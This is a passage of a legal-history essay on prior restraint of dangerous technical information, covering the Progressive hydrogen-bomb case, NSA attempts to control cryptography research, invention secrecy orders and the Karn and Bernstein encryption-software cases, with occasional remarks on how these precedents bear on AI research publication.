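Warren tried once to avoid ruling. The Federation of American Scientists had urged a settlement, and he offered to appoint five mediators, including two senior weapons scientists and two people from the media, to work through the deletions. He gave the parties until two o'clock that afternoon to decide. Earl Munson, the magazine's lawyer, said that the editors' First Amendment rights were not negotiable, according to the Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). Warren said he was disappointed because he had hoped to avoid what "may well establish a dangerous precedent."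 He then issued a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the court's final decision. The article ran to 3,350 words, according to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*, and the government objected only to certain technical passages. One physicist counted eleven lines in the two passages that gave away the basic idea.

### Evidence the defendants could not read

The government's lawyers had to explain why the article was dangerous without making the dangerous information public, so much of the argument took place under seal. Morland and the editors chose not to apply for security clearances, which put them, in his phrase, "on the outside of a security fence" from their own lawyers. On March 21, five days before the hearing, the defense was still guessing what its clients could not print. Munson wrote in a secret brief that "as near as we can tell" the government objected to three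 concepts. John Griffin, the Energy Department's director of classification, answered the next day with a list of three that only partly matched Munson's. Morland first read of the exchange in September, when the case was over.

The magazine printed excerpts from both sides' affidavits in its May issue under the title *The United States vs. The Progressive*. Its editors noted that the Justice Department had refused clearances to three physicists who testified for the defense, and that two more had declined on principle to seek them. None of the five could legally read the article at issue. The government also moved much of the affidavit of Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, into the court's secret file.

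The government's best-known scientific witness was Hans Bethe of Cornell, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the wartime bomb. He swore that the article correctly described the essential design and operation of hydrogen weapons, despite a number of technical errors, and that no public source did so. According to one government affidavit, the countries that had the hydrogen bomb had needed two to nine years to develop it after their first atomic explosion, which suggests how much time was at stake. The Secretaries of State and Defense predicted damage to national security. But one government witness conceded that he was no scientist and could not personally assess the disclosures, so his prediction rested on the other affidavits. The cabinet officers' predictions were therefore not fully independent evidence of the technical danger.

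Defense physicists replied that the ideas were common knowledge in their field. One wrote that the secret "was certainly a major discovery in 1950, but not in 1979." Another thought a competent physicist who had seen Teller's encyclopedia diagram would work it out "not within years, but within hours." A defense affidavit also argued that the government's experts, having worked for decades with the classified answer, might find it hard to judge what an outsider could deduce without it.

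Warren considered appointing his own panel of experts but decided that it would only add more opinions. He concluded that "wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" disagreed completely on the issues. That finding is a problem for the government, which carries the burden of proof. Under the rule that governs film censors, the speaker wins when the evidence is evenly balanced.

### Warren against the Pentagon Papers

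Warren accepted that there is a heavy presumption against any prior restraint. He gave several reasons why the newspapers' victory in 1971 did not help the magazine, and called the existence of a specific statute the "most vital difference" between the cases.

White had asked in 1971 for "express and appropriately limited" authority from Congress, but it is doubtful that the Atomic Energy Act provided it. The injunction clause covers every violation of the act and does not mention the press. The criminal section covers anyone who "communicates, transmits, or discloses" Restricted Data, and Douglas had argued in 1971 that "communicates" in a related statute did not include publishing. Warren wrote that he was "convinced" the words covered a magazine but did not explain why. His reading is natural, since printing a design discloses it to the public.

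More importantly, Congress cannot authorize what the First Amendment forbids. The statute could answer Marshall's objection that judges were making law without Congress, but it was not evidence that the article was dangerous enough to suppress. Warren seems to have sensed this, because he added that he would have granted the injunction even without a statute. If so, the statute did not affect the result, even though he had called it the most vital difference from the Pentagon Papers case.

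Warren's most persuasive distinction concerned the kind of information at issue. The Vietnam study was history, three to twenty years old, while Morland's article explained how a weapon works. But Warren conceded that the article was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need large industries and a corps of skilled scientists. He thought it "could possibly" let a medium-sized nation move faster and give it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys." So the harm he found was faster development, which an official would also allege if someone published an AI laboratory's research methods.

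Warren saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. Morland and Knoll thought their argument depended on those details. They wanted to show that secrecy was not protecting anyone, because a man with a small travel budget could find the secret. Without the technical passages, they could assert this but not demonstrate it. The demonstration may not have been worth the risk, but a judge who decides which facts the public needs is doing much of a censor's job.

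Another of Warren's distinctions was wrong. He wrote that the Supreme Court had agreed in 1971 that the government offered no cogent reason for blocking publication beyond possible embarrassment. The Court had held only that the government had not met its burden, and Justices Stewart and White had voted for the newspapers despite expecting real harm. By making the earlier case look easier than it was, Warren exaggerated how much his own case differed from it.

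Judge Warren's last ground was that the government had passed the Stewart test, but on his own description of the facts it had not. When he restated the test, he left out its key word, "surely." He formally found that publication "will result" in direct, immediate and irreparable damage, but he wrote "could" in the findings leading up to that one and "likelihood" in his legal conclusions. The damage was immediate only because he defined it as the speeding-up of a country's work toward a hydrogen bomb. The weapon itself would come years later, if the government had or acquired an atomic bomb, decided to go further and succeeded.

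### Two possible mistakes

Warren based his decision mainly on the harm each possible error would do. If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights." If he wrongly ruled against the government, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." He reasoned that a country can overthrow a dictator, repeal a bad law or reverse a judge, but it cannot bring back the dead. He called this difference the "disparity of risk."

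Publication can't be undone, which is a good reason for caution, especially when the order is only temporary. The magazine could still print the article after an injunction was lifted, as it eventually did, but no court could recall copies already published.

But Warren compared only the sizes of a certain loss and a possible one, not how likely the possible one was. For the article to cause a nuclear war, a government would have to learn from it something that its own physicists would not soon have worked out, build the bomb earlier as a result, and then use it in a war that would not otherwise have happened. If each step had one chance in ten, given the one before, the chance of the article causing a war would be one in a thousand. If the defense physicists were right that any competent group could find the idea in hours, the chance of the first step would be close to zero, and so would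 the chance of the article causing a war, no matter how many people the war would kill.

The gravity formula that the Supreme Court had used in *Nebraska Press* three years earlier would have required some estimate of this kind, but Warren did not cite the case. Without a probability, his comparison favors an injunction against any publication whose worst imaginable result is bad enough, and officials can usually imagine such a result. The Federation of American Scientists had already told him, in the brief he admired, that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA.

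### Does independent discovery defeat secrecy?

The magazine's main factual argument was that an outsider had found the secret, so foreign governments could find it too, and silencing the outsider would protect nobody. The statute has no exemption for facts that someone discovers independently, but the argument does not depend on the statute's text. If an injunction would not prevent any harm, a court has no reason to issue one, whatever category the information falls into.

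The government replied that Morland had picked the relevant public facts out of a mass of irrelevant ones and put them together, and that the combination was dangerous. Warren agreed that it had taken skill to know what to ask and to guess correctly. He mentioned the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life*. Warren took this to show that a rare person can extract what others cannot, though it might also seem to help the magazine. He also gave an example of experts missing an obvious idea. In the late 1930s, French physicists overlooked an elementary feature of the chain reaction, and nobody noticed the oversight for about a year.

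He also found it telling that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb after some twenty-six years. This is weaker evidence that secrecy worked than it seems, because only six countries had openly tested even an atomic bomb by then. Five of them had gone on to the hydrogen bomb, and the sixth, India, had first tested an atomic bomb only in 1974. Most countries lacked the hydrogen bomb because they lacked the fissile material or the wish to build one, and the secrecy of the design may have had little to do with it.

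Kidder and Bethe argued the point by letter that spring, and Morland later published the exchange in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* (2002). Kidder reported that a Soviet physicist, L. I. Rudakov, had disclosed a closely related idea to an open scientific audience in 1976, and that officials in Washington had then telephoned American laboratories asking them to keep the talk quiet. German and Japanese scientists understood the idea. Livermore's own classification officer had written to Griffin in November 1977 that awareness of the idea was spreading abroad, and had questioned whether staying silent was the best policy. Kidder thought any weapons program would have followed these leads.

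Bethe was not persuaded. He wrote that a foreigner would have to put two scattered articles together and be "very astute" to see the connection, and that the most creative scientists do not read much. He worried about countries like South Africa and Argentina, whose scientists might not be quite good enough to find the principle alone, but not about West Germany or Japan, which might well find it but had decided not to build bombs. He said that France, despite its strong scientists and strong desire, had needed ten years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. (It took eight, from 1960 to 1968.) He also doubted that a foreign spy could have repeated Morland's research, because no South African or Argentine would have got into the factories.

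Kidder and Bethe agreed on what the published articles contained. They disagreed, as Kidder noted, about whether anyone would collect the articles in one place and what a reader would then deduce. Those are the right questions for a court to ask. A secret that one clever amateur has worked out may still have value, but his success makes it more likely that a state with a weapons program could work it out too, because the state has more people and more time. The case for an injunction fails when the particular adversary officials fear would probably discover the secret on its own soon anyway. Bethe at least tried to name those adversaries in his list of countries. Kidder believed that Bethe conceded in the tenth and last letter, a cryptic handwritten note. Some of the letters were secret, and neither side put any of them before Warren.

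### The secret comes out

In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a 1956 Livermore report on a series of hydrogen-bomb tests, UCRL-4725, on an open shelf of the Los Alamos library. He mailed copies to newspapers. Officials had declassified the report and another, UCRL-5280, by mistake, and both had been available to any visitor for several years. In June the government stipulated in writing that UCRL-5280 revealed all three concepts it had called the essential secret.

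*The Progressive* asked Warren to lift the injunction. After a closed hearing, he refused in a second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), dated June 15. He held that an inadvertent declassification did not put the reports in "the public domain," and said he could not tell whether foreign agents had read them. He also found that new articles in the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and the magazine *Fusion* did not justify lifting the injunction, because they were speculative and vague, while Morland's was comprehensive and accurate.

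Warren took his idea of the public domain from *Alfred A. Knopf v. Colby* (1975), in which a federal appeals court held that classified information becomes public only through official disclosure. That case involved a book whose coauthor had promised the CIA to keep its secrets, whereas Morland had made no such promise. Warren also applied the rule in a way that left the magazine with almost no evidence it could use, since he rejected private guesses as unofficial and official papers as released by mistake. When the evidence left him unable to say whether the secret was already out, he kept the injunction in place. He should have resolved that uncertainty against the government, which had the burden of justifying the restraint.

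The appeal moved slowly. On June 21 a judge of the federal appeals court in Chicago refused part of the magazine's request for a faster hearing, leaving the argument set for September 10 (U.S. Supreme Court, 1979). In *Morland v. Sprecher* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court declined on July 2 to order the appeals court to move faster, without discussing the merits. It noted that the defendants had spent close to three months on their own brief and had not objected to the schedule. *The Progressive* was under court order for six months, partly through its own choices, whereas the *New York Times* had gone from its first restraint to a final ruling in 15 days.

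Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in the bomb, wrote an open letter to Senator Charles Percy of Illinois with his own account of how the weapon worked. The *Press Connection*, a Madison newspaper, printed it on September 16. Morland thought the letter contained obvious errors and a very crude drawing. The government nevertheless dropped the case as moot, to what Morland called "everyone's surprise." The ruling by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), a docket entry of October 1, is the single word "DISMISSED." The magazine ran Morland's article as its cover story that November.

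Hansen's letter is imperfect evidence for the independent-discovery argument, because he drew one detail from newspaper coverage of UCRL-4725, which the defense had brought to light because of the lawsuit. The lawsuit had also revealed that a correct answer existed and that Morland's was close to it. The government's case probably made the secret easier to find. It also helped Morland, who collected corrections from press reports, an anonymous letter and the library report while the injunction was in force, and afterward learned more from redacted court papers. The magazine printed his full page of errata a month after the article.

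### What the ruling is worth

A trial judge's decision binds the parties to the case. Other judges, even those in the same courthouse, may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. Warren's ruling has less weight than most because it was preliminary. He had to find only a reasonable likelihood that the government would win, and he decided on affidavits, without a trial. No appeals court reviewed his reasoning, and the injunction ended when the government dropped the case.

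Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* that the opinion "continues to provide precedent for future judicial classification decisions," but this is true only in the loose sense that lawyers can cite it. A government lawyer can point to it as a reasoned example of a court applying the Atomic Energy Act to a magazine and finding the Act's key provisions neither vague nor overbroad. The other side can answer that the government dropped the case before any higher court could rule on Warren's decision.

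The magazine did not win in court. The government dropped the case, as The Progressive's website says, although The Christian Science Monitor's reviewer wrote that Morland and the editors "won." Morland considers the affair a success for free speech. He says activists who knew which companies made which components drove all the bomb contractors out of the business within a few years.

Warren wrote that only time could show how stark the choice had been. India announced in 1998 that it had tested a hydrogen bomb, and North Korea announced the same in 2017. Those dates count against a finding of immediate damage, but they don't prove that the article was harmless, because nobody knows what either program would have done without it.

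In 2015 the Energy Department objected to passages in *Building the H Bomb*, a memoir by Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had worked on the weapon as a young man. According to History News Network, the department's reviewers did not try to compel changes or interfere with publication, and the book came out. The department chose not to sue, although it could have relied on both the statute and Warren's opinion. The History News Network article compared the dispute with the *Progressive* injunction, issued thirty-six years earlier. That suggests that court tests of the born-secret rule have been rare, though it doesn't prove that there were none in between.

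## The first attempts to control private cryptography research, 1976–1985

Nuclear information was the only kind that Congress had made secret from the moment it was created. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, sought similar power over cryptography, the science of codes. This was the government's first attempt to restrain civilian computer research that it had not produced. No statute like the Atomic Energy Act covered cryptography, so officials relied on arms-export rules, patent law and the government's influence as a funder of research.

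In 1976 the Stanford researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people who had never shared a secret key to communicate in secret. The NSA acknowledged that they had worked without access to classified material. But an internal NSA history, declassified in 2009, records that the agency regarded the technique as classified.

### A letter to the engineers

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium with several papers on cryptography. Meyer warned that such publications might violate the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), State Department rules that require a license to export weapons or unclassified technical data about them. The government listed cryptographic devices as weapons, and a journal with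 foreign subscribers arguably exported its contents.

Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which looked into the affair in 1978, reported that the IEEE official who received the letter passed it to members without comment and that copies reached the press. The committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. The IEEE held the symposium anyway, and the government took no action. In *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an account written for a National Academies panel, Wallerstein (1982) reported that the letter led faculty advisers to present some graduate students' papers, so that the students would have their universities' legal backing.

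If Meyer acted alone, his letter was not a government restraint, and nobody could have sued over it. But its threat was credible because ITAR was vague enough to support it.

### Secrecy orders on two inventions

George Davida taught electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. In October 1977 a foundation linked to the university applied for a patent on a cipher device he had invented. On April 21, 1978, the Patent Office ordered him to keep its principles secret from everyone except federal agents. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disobeyed. The order gave no reason, no end date and no method of appeal.

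Davida described his situation to a House subcommittee in 1980, in testimony reproduced in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). He first heard of the order by telephone, in a call that students waiting to see him overheard. His department might already have sent the technical report to anyone who asked for it. The government wanted the names of the people he had sent it to, and he worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked it.

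On about the same day, the NSA obtained an order against Carl Nicolai and two co-inventors in Seattle, who had designed a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Nicolai accused the agency of a plan "to limit the privacy of the American people." Both cases drew heavy press coverage. The Patent Office lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Nicolai and his co-inventors received their patent in February 1980.

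Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print. He had approved the Nicolai order himself after his reviewers disagreed, and he told *Science* that when uncertain, the agency should "err on the side of national security." That approach reverses the burden of proof in the Freedman safeguards, which place it on the government.

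Nicolai's case is the better precedent for privately generated information. Davida had a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), so the government could at least argue that it had a stake in his work.

### How the Invention Secrecy Act works

The Patent Office screens every application it receives. If the government has no property interest in an invention, the Commissioner for Patents shows the application to the defense agencies when he thinks that disclosing the invention might harm national security. If the head of an agency concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security" and requests secrecy, the Commissioner can question the request but must order secrecy and withhold the patent.

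An order lasts one year, and the agency can have it renewed every year without limit. Orders issued during a national emergency continued without renewal until six months after it ended, and the emergency that President Truman declared in December 1950 kept orders in force until March 1979.

Anyone who willfully discloses an invention under a secrecy order risks the fine and prison term that Davida faced, and may lose the patent as well. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Only three appeals reached the Secretary between 1958 and 1980, and each time officials lifted the order before the Secretary decided, so nobody had to defend an order.

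The inventor can claim compensation from the agency once the Patent Office finds the invention patentable, and can sue if the offer is too low. The House committee called this right "more illusory than real." It counted 29 claims against the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. Defense agencies argued that an inventor lost nothing if the government was the only intended customer and did not use the invention. An inventor who hoped to sell to others had to prove what buyers would have paid for something he was forbidden to describe to them.

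David Pelton Moore, who had invented an explosive with a rubber binder, was under an order from March 1956 to April 1957. He testified that the order ended the United Mine Workers' interest in financing production. He waited 19 years to learn that the Navy's test of his material had gone well.

The act covers only people who apply for a patent. Inman emphasized this in his defense, saying that if Davida had published in an academic journal "there would have been no question of a secrecy order." On this view, an order is a condition of asking the government for a monopoly. But the Patent Office held that an order covers the subject matter of an application even after the applicant abandons it, which weakens the argument. An inventor under an order can't regain the right to publish by giving up the patent, so the order works as a ban on speech.

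At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures reported in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The office had issued 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. The latest total, 6,543 for fiscal 2025, comes from two weaker sources. *Your patent sucks*, a video about secrecy orders, also reports 18 new orders on private inventors that year. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an unsigned web article evidently updated since, reports 102 new orders and 30 removed, a net increase of 72 that matches the rise from the official 2024 total.

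Most secrecy orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors, who expect secrecy. The Patent Office calls orders on private inventors "John Doe" orders. Secrecy News' *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly* (2007) called John Doe orders a "constitutional anomaly" that no one had successfully challenged in court. The Federation of American Scientists still called them constitutionally suspect in its review of fiscal 2018, when private inventors received 43 of the 85 new orders. The lack of a ruling against them is weak evidence that they are valid, because few disputes have reached a ruling.

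The Invention Secrecy Act is of little use against most publications about research acceleration, because it applies to patent applications and people don't seek patents on statistics or warnings. A company might patent a training method, but it can avoid the act by publishing without filing or by keeping the method a trade secret.

### The Justice Department's opinion

On May 11, 1978, three weeks after the order against Davida, John Harmon, head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sent a legal opinion to Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser. The office advises the executive branch on the law, and Press had asked whether the ITAR restrictions on "public" cryptography, meaning work done outside the government, were constitutional. A later letter from the office defined the information in question as ideas that private scientists and mathematicians developed "independent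 of government supervision or support."

Harmon concluded that the restrictions violated the First Amendment. ITAR required a license to export technical data and counted disclosure to a foreigner as an export. Since almost any journal or conference has foreigners in its audience, a researcher who wanted to publish safely had to ask the State Department first. Harmon therefore treated the scheme as a prior restraint on ideas. Such a scheme needs the Freedman safeguards, but ITAR did not set a short deadline for a decision or require the government to go promptly to court to justify a refusal. According to the abstract of the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, the scheme lacked "meaningful safeguards."

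He thought a requirement to submit cryptographic work for review before publication might be constitutional if it had proper procedures and precise guidelines about what officials could withhold. He also wanted a clearer sign that Congress saw a need for such a restraint, since the arms-export statute was written only in general terms. The opinion therefore did not rule out a narrower licensing law.

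Harmon found very little precedent and knew of only one published decision on a First Amendment challenge to ITAR. The closest analogy he could find was the control of atomic energy information, which apparently nobody had challenged on First Amendment grounds. Such a challenge arose ten months later, when the government sued *The Progressive*.

The Justice Department did not publish the opinion, and Press treated it as confidential legal advice. The House subcommittee made it public on February 28, 1980. By that September, the academics negotiating with the NSA over restrictions on their own work still had not received copies. Inman testified that the general counsels of the NSA and the Defense Department both disagreed with it. An opinion from Harmon's office normally guides federal agencies but doesn't bind a court. This one did not quickly change the rules. The State Department issued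 a clarification in February 1980 that, in the House committee's view, "seems to clarify little."

At the subcommittee's hearings, H. Miles Foy, a Justice Department lawyer, explained when the government could stop a private person from disclosing defense information. It could use a properly drafted criminal statute if the danger was great enough. Without a statute, it could in rare cases get an injunction against a disclosure that presented a grave danger. It could also enforce an agreement with the person. If there was no statute, no agreement and no extraordinary danger, Foy said, "the Government may have no remedy at all." He declined to comment on whether the Invention Secrecy Act was constitutional.

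### Edler and the foreign customer

Later in 1978, the federal appeals court for the western states considered the same ITAR rules in *United States v. Edler Industries*. Edler, a California aerospace company, had agreed to help a French firm with a technique for making missile parts. The State Department refused it a license, but the company went ahead, and a jury convicted it. The appeals court ordered a new trial.

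The judges saw that ITAR, read literally, could cover a great deal of ordinary scientific exchange, so they read it narrowly instead of striking it down. An exporter needed a license only for technical data "significantly and directly related" to specific items on the government's list of weapons. If the data also had peaceful uses, prosecutors had to prove that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended a military use. The judges held that the licensing rule, read this way, was not an unconstitutional prior restraint.

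The facts favored the government because Edler was teaching a particular customer how to make a particular product, whereas a mathematician speaking at a symposium has no customer. Officials could therefore cite the decision to show that licensing was valid, while *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (Cohn, 1996) cited it on behalf of the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein to argue that the First Amendment protects technical data.

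The Justice Department turned this difference into a rule in 1981, when the State Department proposed new ITAR language. Theodore Olson, who then headed the Office of Legal Counsel, thought the government could require a license from an exporter who arranged to help a foreign enterprise acquire or use technology. It generally could not require one from a person who had no tie to a foreign enterprise and merely knew that someone abroad might use the published information to make arms. Olson's office wrote in *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* that the revised rules still had "a number of constitutionally impermissible applications." Olson advised the State Department to narrow the rules itself rather than leave that to the courts.

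The Office of Legal Counsel went further in an opinion on the Commerce Department's export rules. It concluded that courts would probably uphold a licensing system only if it applied narrowly to exports likely to cause grave harm under the test in the Pentagon Papers case. If the government instead punished disclosure afterward, its rules could cover "a far broader range of conduct." Officials would most naturally use the Commerce Department's rules against AI companies, so the opinion is awkward for any administration that wants to license what those companies publish, though it is only advice. When an engineer relied on the office's opinions in the 1990s, the State Department answered that they dealt with technical data and not with software that could encrypt messages.

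### The NSA's wish for a born-secret rule

In the *Science* interview of October 1978, Inman indicated that the NSA would like authority over cryptography similar to the government's authority over Restricted Data. He worried that foreign governments might learn from new research that their codes were weak and replace them, so the NSA would lose intelligence. Independent researchers might also rediscover principles that protected American codes, and publishing them would help an enemy break those codes. Inman said he could not give details without revealing secrets, so outsiders could not judge how likely either harm was.

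He admitted that he lacked legal power, saying in a January 1979 speech that, to his knowledge, there were "no limitations whatsoever" on publishing private cryptographic research within the United States. The House committee found "no shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born secret, but warned that they could become so "by regulation or by agreement" if Congress did nothing.

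In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the NSF, which paid for much academic research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control of all cryptographic work. NSF officials replied that they had checked two years earlier and learned that no such directive covered research. One of the visitors said the NSA would have to get a law passed. The NSF agreed to let the NSA review the technical quality of grant proposals, but reserved the right to fund them regardless of the reviews.

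In 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF that publishing the likely results of two grant proposals, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would seriously damage national security. He proposed that the NSA fund the work instead. Adleman refused because he worried about what would happen if the agency wanted to classify his results and he objected. The NSF approved his grant that December on the new condition that he report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the same wording and negotiated different terms before he received his grant in September 1981. The government could impose the condition because it was paying for the research, and nothing in the export rules or the patent law would have given it this kind of control over their papers.

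### Voluntary review

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with money from the NSF. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered requiring researchers to submit every paper on cryptography to the NSA before publication. None of them had sought a security clearance, and they rejected the idea partly because they could not tell how much secrecy was needed.

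In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would reply promptly with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and explain them "to the extent feasible." An author who disagreed could ask for review by a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and publishers could ignore the process, including the committee's advice.

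Davida was the only member of the group to refuse. In a minority report he argued against any restraint. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be a first step toward a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

Wallerstein reported that the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers by 1982. The whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA objected to two of the papers it reviewed, and the parties settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The figures suggest that few papers posed any danger even in the NSA's own judgment, which supports the researchers' case against a mandatory rule. They don't show that the system caught the dangerous papers, because authors chose whether to submit their work.

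The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might be published before the agency finished reviewing it, since journals were reviewing manuscripts at the same time. A voluntary system also offered little protection against an author determined to publish. But it raised few constitutional problems, as long as authors could refuse to take part without penalty.

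Wallerstein doubted that the model would transfer easily to other fields. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and one agency that understood the subject as well as they did. AI research in 2026 involves far more people, many of them at competing companies. But METR's agreement to let Anthropic redact its report shows that private parties can arrange review before publication without a government agency.

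### NSDD-189

Officials also tried to control unclassified research outside cryptography. In February 1980 the Commerce Department invoked its export rules to bar foreign scientists from a California conference on new computer technology. It relented after the State Department intervened, but imposed conditions on what technical information participants could share.

President Reagan set a general policy on restricting research on September 21, 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It covers "fundamental research," meaning basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. Under the directive, the products of this research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government must classify it. Otherwise,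 the government may not restrict how researchers conduct or report the work, except as a statute provides.

The exception for statutes is large because it preserves the export laws and the Invention Secrecy Act. The definition also excludes proprietary research and industrial development, so the directive does not directly protect a company that funds its own AI research and keeps most of it secret. The directive would cover a university team with a federal grant to measure research acceleration if the team meant to publish.

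Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that NSDD-189 remained in force, and in 2010 the Defense Department told its staff to follow it. No later president seems to have publicly withdrawn it, so it is probably still in effect. But it is a presidential instruction to federal agencies, so a researcher would have difficulty enforcing it in court, and a president can replace it without asking Congress.

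## Encryption software as speech: Karn, Bernstein and Junger, 1994–2003

In 1978 the Justice Department advised that the arms-export rules violated the First Amendment when applied to private cryptographers, but the State Department kept applying them. In the 1990s an engineer, a graduate student and a law professor each challenged the rules in court. All three wanted to distribute software, so judges faced the question of whether a text is speech if a computer can also run it, which academic papers had never raised.

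### The book and the disk

The government feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use good encryption to hide their messages from American intelligence. A State Department official gave that reason in a sworn statement that Judge Betty Fletcher quoted at length in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Officials therefore required a license to export encryption software, and they treated posting it on the internet as an export because people abroad could download it. The government opened a criminal investigation of Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, after the program appeared online.

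Printed matter was exempt from export controls. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* ended with many pages of source code, the program text that people write and read in a language such as C. (A program called a compiler turns source code into object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs.) In early 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, asked the State Department whether he could export the book. Officials answered that it was in the public domain and outside their control. He then asked about a disk containing the same code, and they said it was a munition because it held each program in its own file, ready to compile.

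Karn sued, and in March 1996 Judge Charles Richey, in Washington, ruled for the government in *Karn v. Department of State*. Richey assumed without deciding that the code was speech. He found the rule content-neutral because officials were concerned with what the disk would help foreigners do, regardless of the ideas the code expressed, so he applied the intermediate test from the draft-card case. He found that the government had an important interest in keeping foreign messages readable and that Karn could still spread the same information in print. Karn argued that people abroad already had these algorithms, but Richey said this was a foreign-policy judgment that courts should leave to the President.

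The government could cite the exemption for books as proof that it did not object to the ideas, but its opponents could reply that a foreigner who wanted the code on a disk could type it in from the book. In 1997 the company behind PGP exported its source code in printed volumes running to thousands of pages, and volunteers in Europe scanned them back into a computer. Intermediate scrutiny requires a rule to advance the government's interest, and Richey hardly asked how far this one did. In January 1997 a federal appeals court returned the case to the trial court because the Commerce Department had taken over encryption licensing, so no higher court endorsed his reasoning.

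### Snuffle

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein designed an encryption method he called Snuffle. He built it around a one-way hash function, which reduces any input to a short output that nobody can use to recover the input. The State Department controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions. Bernstein thought this distinction absurd, and he wrote Snuffle partly to show that anyone could turn a hash function into an encryption system.

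Bernstein described his encryption method in a paper with mathematical equations and in two C programs that together filled fewer than four printed pages. He submitted them to the State Department in June 1992, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Later he wrote out the programs step by step in English. Officials told him that he needed a license for all of it, even the paper. He sued on February 21, 1995, and that June the State Department said that its rules did not restrict the paper.

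The case went to Judge Marilyn Hall Patel in San Francisco. On April 15, 1996, three weeks after Richey's ruling, she refused to dismiss it and held that source code is speech, which Richey had only assumed. Patel reasoned that recipes and do-it-yourself manuals are often purely functional and still count as speech, and she gave the hydrogen-bomb article as another example. She considered even object code a language.

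That December, Patel held in *Memorandum and Order* that licensing speech about encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. She also found part of the exemption for academic information too vague, but rejected Bernstein's claims that the definition of "export" was vague and that the rules as a whole were overbroad.

President Clinton had already ordered encryption licensing moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which issued rules under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) on December 30, 1996. The new rules largely kept the old policy, and Patel struck them down too, on August 25, 1997. Her order protected Bernstein and "anyone who seeks to use, discuss or publish plaintiff's encryption program" (quoted in Vile, 2017, *Bernstein v. United States Department of States (District Court of California) (1997)*). Two weeks later she suspended the order while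 the government appealed.

### The panel's reasoning

On May 6, 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Fletcher's opinion applied the test from a 1988 Supreme Court case about a mayor in Lakewood, Ohio, who decided which newspapers could put vending boxes on the sidewalk. Under that test, a speaker can challenge a licensing law as a whole, without first applying for a license, if the law gives officials wide discretion and is closely enough connected to expression.

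Fletcher easily concluded that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. Commerce officials could refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests," and the rules gave no further guidance. She thought this little better than no constraint at all. The government promised that officials would not discriminate by content, but under the Lakewood case judges may not rely on officials' good faith.

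On expression, she relied on sworn statements from programmers and cryptographers. Harold Abelson, an MIT professor, used square roots as an example. The square root of 2 is the number that gives 2 when multiplied by itself, but that definition doesn't explain how to find it. An ancient method starts with a guess of 1 and averages it with 2 divided by the guess, which gives 1.5. Repeating the step with 1.5 gives about 1.417, close to the true value of about 1.414. Abelson wrote the method in English and then in a programming language, and both versions convey the same know-how. Cryptographers prefer the programming language because it is precise and because colleagues can compile the code and attack it to find weaknesses.

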